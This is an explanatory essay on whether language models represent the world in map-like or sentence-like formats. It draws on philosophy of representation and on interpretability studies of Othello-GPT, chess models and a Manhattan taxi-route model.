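# Map-like and sentence-like world models inside language models

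## Maps, sentences and how to tell them apart inside a network

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. Researchers can often read facts about the world from the numbers inside such a network, such as where a city lies, when an event took place, or which colour belongs to which object. Networks trained on lists of board-game moves or on taxi routes contain similar information about the board or the streets. These internal structures are usually called "world models", though authors disagree about how much the term should imply. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, quotes a demanding definition by Yildirim and Paul, under which a world model must both preserve the structure of what it represents and affect behaviour.

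A network could represent a town in a form like a street plan or like a page of directions, and showing that it has the information doesn't tell us which. The two can cover the same streets, but people use and correct them differently and make different kinds of mistakes with them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for decades over whether human and animal thought is more like the plan or the directions. The same question now arises for language models, where researchers have the practical advantage of being able to inspect and change the network's internals.

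### Format and content

The content of a representation is what it is about. Its format is how its parts fit together and how a system uses them. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, points out that one could turn any map into an extremely long sentence by cutting it into tiny cells and stating the colour of each. The sentence would carry the map's information without working as a map. The physical material doesn't determine the format either, since ink, pins and computer memory can all hold the same map. For Camp, the format shows in how users get information out, which other representations the system can produce, and how a change to one part affects the content of the whole.

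A language model's internal states are lists of numbers, which can implement either a map or a sentence. Its output consists of sentences, but the state that produced them need not be structured like a sentence. We therefore can't infer from either fact whether the model's world model is map-like or sentence-like.

### The sentence-like format

The best-known account of a sentence-like format is the language of thought hypothesis, which goes back to a book that Jerry Fodor published in 1975. Thinking, on this view, runs on internal symbols that combine by rules, roughly as words do. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, present it as a thesis about the structure of mental representations, which makes it a claim about format. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, break the format down into six properties:

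- Discrete constituents: separate parts stand for an individual and for each of its features. Delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and the other words survive. In a picture of a pink square, the patch that shows the colour is also the patch that shows the shape.
- Role-filler independence: an item stays the same item whatever role it fills, and a role stays the same role whatever fills it. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same roles and the same names, with the names exchanged.
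- Predicate-argument structure: a predicate applies to an argument and yields something true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
- Logical operators: there are separate symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- Inferential promiscuity: the system can draw inferences from the representation automatically, without going through natural language.
- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

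Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require predicate-argument structure to be in the vehicle, meaning the internal state that does the representing. This matters for networks because one unit in a very simple network could stand for the fact that John smokes without having separate parts for John and smoking. The network would express the fact, but the unit would not count as having predicate-argument structure.

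They treat each of the six properties as a scale on which a format can be more or less language-like, not as part of a definition. Many of the properties, perhaps all, are unnecessary for a language of thought. They bet that the properties cluster, so that evidence for some raises the odds of the rest. But the evidence for clustering comes from human adults, infants and animals. A network that learned by predicting text has a very different history, and it may well have some of the properties without the others. Finding reusable names in a model is therefore not enough reason to assume that it also has an internal "not".

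### The map-like format

In a sentence, predication can attach a very wide range of properties to a very wide range of things, and it adds almost no meaning of its own. Camp argues that putting a marker on a map always means that a particular thing is at that location. The way a map combines its parts carries spatial content, because spatial relations on the paper represent spatial relations on the ground. Camp describes this structure as holistic and largely flat. Changing only the word order of "Bob loves Mary" produces a different claim, and she has not been able to construct a map that does the equivalent.

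Michael Rescorla's *Predication and cartographic representation* (2009) also denies that maps contain predication in Frege and Tarski's sense. His companion paper, *Cognitive maps and the language of thought* (2009), extends the idea to mental maps. It discusses models of navigation from probabilistic robotics that compute over maps with geometric rather than logical structure. Psychologists use "cognitive map" in a related way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it as a representation of an array of objects in a common framework that allows detours and shortcuts.

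Nothing in a network sits to the left of anything else in the relevant sense, which raises the question of whether a network can contain a map at all. Camp had already asked in *Thinking with maps* (2007) whether thought could occur in maps, but her 2018 argument deals with physical maps. A footnote to that argument says that a structure in a computer or a brain is still a map if it has the function of representing a domain with spatial structure (in a broad sense of "spatial"), and if its elements are related in such a way that operating on those relations automatically produces matching changes in what the structure represents. This condition can be tested, at least in part.

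The strengths of maps come with limits on what they can express. In Camp's example, to show on a map that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, the mapmaker has to put a particular person, or type of person, somewhere. "Everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun" is even harder to show. The mapmaker can put a gun marker with every red-shirt marker and hope that readers take the set to be complete. Negation is also hard to show, because ordinary maps have no mark for "not" and the mapmaker can only leave a space empty. Special conventions, such as stripes to show alternatives, help somewhat, but Camp thinks that the meaning then comes from the values assigned to the marks and not from the way the marks combine.

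Philosophers disagree about whether an empty space on a map means absence. Rescorla draws on Casati and Varzi for what he calls the Absence Intuition, which holds that if a map has a marker for mountains, a spot without that marker signifies that there are no mountains there. A predicate has no such effect, since the sentence "Ben Nevis is a mountain" implies nothing about other places. Rescorla uses this contrast to argue against Casati and Varzi's own view that maps contain predicates. Camp thinks the contrast is less sharp. The intuition is strong for a published navigation map, but if she sketches the way from a hotel to a party and draws one petrol station before a crucial turn, nobody concludes that the route has no others. How much a blank means depends on how complete a reader may expect the map to be. The ambiguity is worse inside a network, because every position in a vector holds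 some number. A value near zero might mean "nothing here" or "no information", and only the way later processing treats it can show which.

### Four towns, held in two ways

Suppose that four towns lie at A(0,0), B(3,0), C(3,4) and D(0,4), with the first number giving kilometres east and the second kilometres north. One system holds them as a map with four markers. Another holds four sentences:

- B is 3 km east of A.
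- C is 4 km north of B.
- D is 3 km west of C.
- D is 4 km north of A.

The map and the list describe the same layout, and neither has an entry for the distance from A to C. Someone with the map can measure it with a ruler and get 5 km, while someone with the list has to combine the first two sentences and calculate √(3² + 4²) = 5. Camp uses the established term "free ride" for information that comes with a map's layout but would have to be inferred from a list.

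A new survey puts C at (6,4). Updating the map means moving one marker, which has the following effect on the six distances.

| Pair | Before (km) | After (km) |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 3 |
| A–C | 5 | about 7.2 |
| A–D | 4 | 4 |
| B–C | 4 | 5 |
| B–D | 5 | 5 |
| C–D | 3 | 6 |

On the map, all three distances that involve C change at once, and the other three stay the same. In the list, the obvious correction is to replace "C is 4 km north of B" with "C is 3 km east and 4 km north of B". If nothing else changes, the four sentences contradict one another, because going by way of C puts D at (3,4) while the last sentence still puts it at (0,4). The list does not show which sentence to repair, since one could correct the distance between C and D or move D. Camp centres her case on this difference. Nobody can draw a map whose spatial relations are only partly up to date, but it is easy to update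 only some of a set of sentences and leave the set inconsistent but well formed.

The contrast depends on which sentences the list contains. If they give coordinates, such as "A is at (0,0)" and "B is at (3,0)", changing the sentence about C produces no contradiction, and every distance calculated afterwards is correct. One of the theories that Camp criticises, by Ian Pratt, treats a map as this kind of collection of symbols paired with coordinates. She objects that it turns spatial relations into conclusions to derive, whereas a map has them directly. The objection is reasonable for paper maps, but in a network, a store of coordinates with a routine for calculating from them could be mistaken for a map in quite a few experiments.

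A graph consists of points and links, and it records what connects to what but not distances. If roads join the towns in a loop from A to B to C to D and back to A, C is two links from A both before and after the survey, because moving C changes no connection. Adding the road lengths to the links does not fix the layout. With straight roads of 3, 4, 3 and 4 km, the four-sided figure can change shape, and the distance from A to C could be anything between 1 and 7 km. A graph can still be map-like in Camp's broad sense, as a map of connections. A test for one has to compare neighbours and routes, because a poor match in distances would not rule it out.

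### What researchers measure and change in a network

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a separate stream of processing for each token position. Every layer reads from the stream, transforms what it reads and writes the result back. A component called attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can take in information from an earlier "cup". The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed when the model runs. An activation with n numbers is also a point in a space of n dimensions, so we can describe distance and layout inside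 a model.

Researchers usually fit a linear probe to find out what information an activation carries. For the towns, they would collect the activation h at each town's name and look for weights w and a constant b that bring w·h + b close to the town's known east coordinate. A second probe does the same for north. They must then test each probe on towns not used in the fitting, because when h has thousands of numbers and there are only a few dozen towns, some choice of w will fit almost any set of coordinates.

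Success on new towns shows that the information is present and that a simple weighted sum can extract it, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect on its output. The crudest way is ablation, which disables some units. The results are hard to interpret because networks tend to spread one piece of information over many units and to use one unit for several pieces. A more selective method fits a probe for a property, removes from the activations whatever that probe can detect, fits another probe to what remains, and repeats. If the model then gets worse at a task, it was probably relying on that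 property.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on the same sentence about Germany. The researcher then repeats the Germany run, replacing one activation with the matching one from the France run. If the answer moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that affects the answer. A researcher with a probe for the east coordinate can also push an activation along the probe's direction. This is the closest equivalent to moving a marker on a map.

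Static word embeddings serve as a control. They give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and do not process the sentence at hand. Relations among these vectors can still be orderly. Williams recounts a 2013 result in which Mikolov and colleagues, working with an early language model, subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen". If a probe finds the same layout of towns in static vectors as in a large model, the layout was already present in word statistics, so the probe is not evidence that the larger model computed it. This control matters most for claims about cities and dates.

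### Correspondence, and correspondence that does work

The underlying notion is structural correspondence, a pairing of each internal state with a thing in the world such that the relations among the states preserve the pattern of relations among the things. In a metric map, the distance between the vectors for any two towns would be roughly proportional to the distance between the towns. The internal relation can be different from the external one. Williams's standard example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the animal is in a certain spot. Cells for adjacent spots have strong excitatory connections, whether or not they are next to each other in the brain.

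With enough freedom in choosing the pairing and the relations, one can find correspondences of this kind nearly everywhere, so most philosophers who base a theory of representation on them add a further condition. Nicholas Shea's version, which Williams adapts for language models, is that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this into two requirements.

One requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relation itself. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in hue, and that their hues line up with something in the environment. Nothing in the brain reacts to the hue of a neuron, so the hues represent nothing. The other requirement is success relevance, which means that the system does better at its task because the correspondence holds. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match the distances among asteroids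 in a far galaxy, and the frog's brain might even respond to those distances in its activity. The match would still not help explain how the frog catches flies. The place cells plausibly meet both requirements. In several models of route planning, the network of cells runs offline, while the rat is not moving, and uses its connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

Success relevance raises a problem for language models that it does not raise for rats. Text statistics partly mirror the world, so a layout that matches geography may contribute to a model's success only because it matches how people write about places. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting the model's internal geometry towards the facts in one condition and towards the word statistics in another, then comparing the effects on performance. The test needs cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example,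 Canberra is the capital of Australia, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney".

It also requires deciding what counts as performing well. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had yet written about it, "Warsaw" would still be the most likely continuation, but it would be false. Initial training would reward that answer, though later training on human ratings can reward the true one. Williams concludes that we should judge a model by the standard its training applied, and notes that an existing experiment on geography did not do so. The argument is persuasive, but a model that reaches likely answers through an accurate layout would still be exploiting that layout.

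### Five tests

The four towns suggest five things to look for in a model. None is enough on its own to identify a format, and they fail in different ways.

A researcher can start by comparing the distances among the activations for A, B, C and D with the distances on the ground, or by fitting probes for the two coordinates. A good match on towns left out of the probe's training data establishes that a structural correspondence exists. The two methods can disagree, because a pair of probes picks out one plane in a space of thousands of dimensions. The towns may form a correct map within that plane while their distances in the full space reflect population or language. A good match also cannot distinguish a map from a stored list of coordinates. A poor match does not rule out a map, because the layout may be curved or may sit in a layer that nobody examined.

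To test whether the model uses the map, a researcher can move C and check whether the model's answers change to match C's new position. If a push in the "east" direction makes the model treat C as further east, and a random push of the same size does not, the activation has a causal role. A drop in accuracy alone is weaker evidence, because an activation unlike any that arose in training can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to geography. Williams adds that showing that one activation matters does not show that the relations between activations matter, and a map consists of relations. To show that the relations matter, the researcher has to vary the distance between two towns and find an effect that depends on it.

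Unstated relations, such as the 5 km between A and C, test for the free ride. A correct answer is weak evidence, because the model could also calculate the distance from a list using Pythagoras' theorem, or may have seen the answer in training. Using invented towns rules out recall. Hidden calculation is harder to rule out, since a model can do a good deal of it across its layers before producing a single token. If the model derives relations from separate entries, those that need a longer chain of premises should become readable in later layers, or the model should get them wrong more often. With a finished layout, the length of the chain should matter much less. The probe also has to be simple, because a complex one could do a calculation that the model never did.

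Camp prefers evidence about how far an edit spreads, because judgements about what a reader gets "directly" can be dismissed as mere psychology. Moving C should change the distances A–C, B–C and C–D, but not the other three. If A–C stays at 5 km, that suggests the model stores each distance separately, unless the researcher changed only a copy on its way to the output and not the underlying store. If A–B changes too, the edit probably changed more than C's position. The correct pattern is evidence against a list of pairwise relations, but not against a list of coordinates. Ruling out a list of coordinates as well requires evidence about how the model derives relations from positions.

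A sentence-like format should do best on the test of recombining names and roles. Swapping the names in "C is 4 km north of B" gives "B is 4 km north of C" and leaves every other entry in the list unchanged. Swapping the markers for B and C on the original map makes the same change but also alters four distances: A–B goes from 3 to 5 km, A–C from 5 to 3, B–D from 5 to 3 and C–D from 3 to 5. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues are referring to this difference when they deny that maps have full role-filler independence.

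New combinations prove little, since Camp notes that a fixed stock of markers and coordinates also yields indefinitely many maps. A better test is whether the same internal item for "B" appears unchanged in different roles, and whether one can change its role without changing other facts. The result applies only to the information tested, because one model could store the positions of towns in a layout but the names of their mayors as separate pairs. A vector code may also fit neither description. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list vectors in similarity spaces as a possible format separate from mental maps, and some philosophers doubt that the evidence can establish a single format.

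## Othello boards recovered from lists of moves

Othello is a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. Two black and two white discs stand in the centre at the start. Players take turns placing one of their own discs on an empty square. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then turns over the trapped discs, which changes their colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares where the players placed their discs. Someone with the record has to replay the game to find the colour of the disc on D3 after thirty moves, because that disc may have changed colour several times.

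Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, and each activation consists of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). Each token starts with a random vector, so the set-up doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4. The model was trained only on moves, without any prose, the rules or a picture of the board. The results therefore concern what a transformer can extract from sequences of moves, and don't establish whether models trained on ordinary text do anything similar.

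The researchers trained one version on championship games, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network still made errors only 0.02% of the time.

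### Reading and changing the squares

Li and colleagues then fitted probes that classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, only a few points better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer neural networks, reached an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so their accuracy came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from the probes themselves.

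To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers changed it. Given a partial game, they chose a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed from white to black. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards, because a later layer could restore the original colour from information the edit had not reached. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, against 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, and for which it therefore can't have memorised the right answers, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59.

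The linear probes failed because of how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe was enough with these labels. To see why, let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × p = +1. No weighted sum of m and p can reproduce their product, so a linear probe for "black" can fail even when the activation encodes both m and p perfectly. The table gives accuracies for the network trained on random games, with Li and colleagues' error rates converted to accuracies.

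| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Nonlinear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| 6 | 78.4% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 77.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 99.5% |

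Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got the same mine/yours/empty accuracies to within 0.1 percentage points at every layer.

Linear coding also makes interventions simpler. To turn a disc over, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for its square to the activation at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. A blank space on a map can mean that nothing is there or only that information is missing. In Othello-GPT, a blank square means that no disc is there. The "empty" direction for a square is nearly the opposite of the signal that somebody has played there (the average cosine similarity is −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite), and pushing an activation in that direction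 changes the predicted moves as it should for a vacant square.

The model does not always depend on the board that probes can read from it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer network that chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of the board from it, but changing the board in its activations did not make its moves fit the new board. In their eight-layer network, interventions worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, though the probes were close to their most accurate there. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the correct legal moves sometimes emerge at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a method that needs less computation may be enough. Interventions after move 30 still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with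 a baseline of 1.99, which suggests that the model combines more than one method.

### Why accurate probes do not show a map

Researchers usually print the decoded squares on an eight-by-eight grid, so the result looks like a map of the game because they supply the layout. Suppose we shuffle the names of the squares, so that the probe's output for C4 and the true content of C4 both appear at H1. Each of the 64 classifiers still receives the same activations and has the same right answers. The overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the individual squares, so it doesn't depend on how the squares are arranged. The probes would still score 99.6% on the shuffled board, even though neighbouring squares would be scattered and the squares of a diagonal would no longer form a line.

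Probe accuracy is therefore evidence for 64 statements of the form "C4 is mine", but not for any statement about where C4 is. The same is true of any set of separate classifiers, however accurate. The network can't learn the locations from the squares' names either. If someone renamed the squares throughout all 20 million games, a network that starts from random vectors would learn equally well. Any spatial arrangement inside it has to come from regularities in the order and combination of moves.

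The interventions add some evidence, but less than one might expect. Moving one of the four towns in the earlier example changes several distances, whereas turning over the disc on E6 leaves the other 63 squares as they were, as it would in either a map or a list of 64 sentences. The interventions do show that the predicted moves change correctly. Since legality in Othello depends on straight lines, the network must contain information about which squares are in line with each other. It could hold that information as a rule book with entries such as "H3 is playable if G2 is yours and F1 is mine". A complete rule book would determine the layout of the whole board even if nothing in the activations were arranged like a board.

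Evidence for a layout could come from the activations, if the directions for neighbouring squares were systematically close together, or from the weights, if the network's internal rules followed rows, columns and diagonals. Researchers have looked at both, though less directly than the work on Manhattan taxi routes, which tested adjacency itself.

### Is there a grid among the directions?

Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the directions for different squares can be compared. Li and colleagues reduced these directions to three dimensions with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the dimensions along which the data vary most, and drew lines between the points for neighbouring squares. The lines formed something like a bent grid for the trained network and a jumbled version of one for the untrained network. Li and colleagues suggest that the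 shape may simply reflect correlations between neighbouring squares.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) puts more weight on this picture, arguing that the network could have scattered its directions at random and tracked spatial relations by other means. That is true, and the grid is clearer in the trained network. But a partial grid also appears in an untrained network, which has learned nothing about Othello, so that grid must come from the games on which the researchers fitted the probes. If the contents of neighbouring squares are correlated, their probes will tend to end up with similar weights whatever the network has learned. A more convincing test would measure how well distances between directions match distances on the board, then subtract the match found in an untrained network.

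Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the first layer, the features that best identified the state of a square were concentrated on corners and edges, which Du and colleagues interpret as the model capturing the board's shape. Corners and edges also differ from other squares in when players reach them and how often their discs change colour, so the features may reflect those statistics without representing the board's layout.

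Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, share the concern that probes do not show how a model arranges information globally. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Some runs started from models already trained on ordinary text, which often made performance worse. On the full championship data, GPT-2 had an error rate of 5.6% when trained from scratch and 13.6% when first trained on text.

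They then took the final-layer activations of two models for the same positions and looked for a linear transformation to align one set with the other. After alignment, the average cosine similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models and the data. Yuan and Søgaard treat this as stronger evidence for the board layout than probes can give. However, the method compares one model with another, and two models that both held the board as 64 unordered entries would also align, because they would carry the same contents at the same point in each game. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, the ones trained on random games still got from about a quarter to over a third of their moves wrong, so whatever they shared was not yet a reliable board.

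In a more direct test of layout in the same paper, Yuan and Søgaard took the model's top candidate for the next move and looked for the square whose vector was most similar. In the examples they show, that square is adjacent to the candidate. If this held across the whole board, it would be real evidence of a layout, since shuffling the names of the squares would destroy the pattern, but a handful of examples cannot establish that it does. The paper's abstract also reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board, but the similarity scores between models do not measure this.

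*MetaOthello* (2026) compares directions within a single network that learned more than one version of the rules. For the ordinary game and a variant called NoMidFlip, the directions for the same square and content had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and later layers. Rotating one set to fit the other improved this by at most about 0.05. The network seems to use the same code for the board's contents under both sets of rules, which is evidence against a code built entirely around one set. However, both versions use the same squares, so the directions would match just as well if they had no spatial order.

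A set of linear probes for Othello-GPT has 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. The method doesn't require the direction for "mine" on C4 to be related to the direction for "mine" on F7, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) argues that they are related. A tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, has one vector for each square and one for each kind of content. It binds a square to its content by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, then adds up the results for all the squares. If this describes Othello-GPT well, squares and contents are separate reusable items that combine freely. That would be close to role-filler independence, which is evidence for a sentence-like format, although markers on a grid recombine in the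 same way. Each square would also have a single vector, and those 64 vectors would allow a better test of spatial order than 192 separate directions.

The activations after OthelloGPT's sixth layer contain no second, more map-like copy of the board that linear probes can read. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe for each square at this depth, with an accuracy of 99.4%. When they removed the directions that these probes used and trained new probes on what remained, accuracy fell to 33%, the level of guessing among three options. If the activations contain a grid, it lies in the arrangement of the removed directions or in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

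### Rules that follow the lines of the board

The evidence from the weights is better. In the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked at individual neurons. They identified 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each consisting of an empty square, then an unbroken run of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own discs, all in a straight line. Each pattern is fixed by its two end squares, which must share a row, column or diagonal and have at least one square between them. Counting both directions, that gives 336 patterns in rows, 336 in columns and 364 on diagonals.

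Neurons in the second half of the network correspond to groups of these patterns. Lin and colleagues measured how well each neuron detected patterns using F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Counting only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal, they found that neurons scoring above 0.99 in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Under looser criteria, the figure was 90.6%. Disabling a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Neurons in the last layer instead lowered the probabilities of legal moves. Lin and colleagues think this helps the model spread its prediction evenly, since every legal move is equally likely in random games.

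Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, which predicted the neuron's activity from a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers also tested whether the neurons were specific to particular lines. For each playable square, they disabled the neurons for one line that could make a move there legal. They then compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. The move's probability fell by 0.057 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. It dropped below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases in the first group and 1.5% in the second. When the researchers left out the sixteen central squares, these percentages were 7.7% and 0.8%.

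The size of the effect depends heavily on the measure, from about twofold to about tenfold, and the model still predicts most moves after losing the neurons that supposedly make them legal. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms must be involved. Still, the relabelling argument cannot explain the spatial selectivity of a neuron that responds to one diagonal through H3 but not to a row through H3, because the neuron's inputs would no longer form a line if the squares were shuffled.

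Lines of squares also matter for working out the board. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one rule involving four squares in line. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, reports that most attention components attend to the moves of only one player. They appear to copy each disc's colour from earlier points in the game, with extra weight on the moves that turned it over. Maar's simplified version of this process agreed with the real attention output on 82% of occupied squares. Maar also found a neuron in the second layer that responds to a capture along a single diagonal, from H7, G6 or F5 to C2.

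But such neurons failed a broader test. Maar assigned neurons to rules for turning discs over, then disabled all the neurons in a layer except those whose rule applied to the current move. If single neurons carried out the rules, the right discs should still have turned. In most layers the result was no better than with every neuron disabled. Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out neat rules, and says the code may have contained a mistake. Combined with the partial effects Singh and colleagues found, the result suggests that the rules are real regularities in the network but that many neurons together carry out each one.

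### Many local rules, or one board?

Lin and colleagues suspect that the model uses a large collection of independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a compact procedure for Othello. Some rules are wrong in certain cases. The one about A4 gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the error persists until later layers correct it. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corners and edges are rarely playable early on.

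If this is right, it counts against the map-like reading. With a map, "go one square diagonally" is a single operation that works anywhere on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to have one set of neurons for a diagonal through H3 and another for the parallel diagonal through G6. The spatial relation would then be implicit in many separate entries, as in the imagined rule book, and the model could not apply it to new places.

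Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post replied that an ordinary program for finding legal moves, with loops over squares and directions, also becomes a long series of local checks when it runs. On hardware that runs all the checks at once, as a transformer does, only the checks would be visible. One commenter noted that the obvious way of computing the board takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has only eight layers. Another pointed out that the model can't use the finished board from an earlier move to compute the current one, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. Partial, error-prone rules that correct one another may be close to the best such a network can do.

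The reply shows that a network can use local rules and still represent a board, and that those rules may be how it computes and reads the board. It does not show that the network represents the layout as a whole. The 1,036 patterns have a short common description because Othello does, but the network's weights may still share nothing between one diagonal and the next. An experiment could test this by leaving every game that contains a particular pattern out of training, then checking whether the network still recognises the move that the pattern makes legal. Success would suggest that the model applies one relation across the board, and failure would suggest that it stores each pattern separately.

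For now, the most plausible description is a mixed one, in which the activations store the contents of each square as a separate entry, probably with reusable parts, and the weights that update and read those entries hold most of the spatial relations. Researchers can change one entry without disturbing the rest. The model uses relations that correspond to the lines of the board, but none of these experiments changed the distance between two squares' directions in the activations to see whether the moves depended on it, which is the kind of evidence Williams's condition for an exploited map requires. Othello may not need such a map, because its rules depend on which squares are adjacent and in line, and a graph with links labelled by direction can represent this without distances.

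### Chess

The Othello experiments grew out of work on chess. According to Li and colleagues, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games in *Learning chess blindfolded* (2021). The model learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and its predictions suggested that it was tracking the pieces, but Toshniwal and colleagues did not investigate what form its internal board took. Yuan and Søgaard list Karvonen's *Emergent world models and latent variable estimation in chess-playing language models* (2024) among the studies that extended the analysis of board states from Othello to other games. A probe for each square of a chessboard is open to the same relabelling argument, but chess could provide a harder test of layout. In Othello every capture runs along a line, whereas in chess a bishop and a rook on the same square reach different squares, and a knight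 jumps to squares that are not in line with it. A network with separate entries would need different ones for each type of piece at each position, while a shared layout could serve all of them. Evidence that the rules for rooks, bishops and knights draw on the same directions would therefore favour a map more clearly than anything in Othello does.

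## A street map of Manhattan learned from taxi routes

The Othello probes recovered the contents of each square but not which squares were neighbours. A street map mostly records which places connect, so routes through a city test layout more directly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each street running from one intersection to the next in one of eight compass directions. Each training example gives an origin and a destination, then the turns between them (such as N, NW or E), then a stop token. The intersections along the way are left out, so the model has to infer the taxi's location.

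They trained separate models on shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides, on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and on random walks. The random-walk data contained 91 million routes. The model trained on it had 48 layers, and each of its activations had 1,600 numbers.

### Judging the map by the routes

The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection from the random-walk model 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether next moves are legal is a weak test, because different situations often allow the same moves. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would choose a legal one in more than 99% of positions.

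They therefore looked at longer continuations. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal continuation of one is also a legal continuation of the other. To measure compression, they sampled 30 continuations from the model after one route. The pair passed only if the model gave every turn in all 30 a probability above 1% after the other route. A second metric, distinction, tests whether the model separates routes that end in different places. The random-walk model's recall on distinction was 1.00, but it scored only 0.50 on compression. An Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression. Lowering the probability threshold to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.79. Lowering it to 0.0001% raised the score to 0.99, but recall on distinction fell to 0.11.

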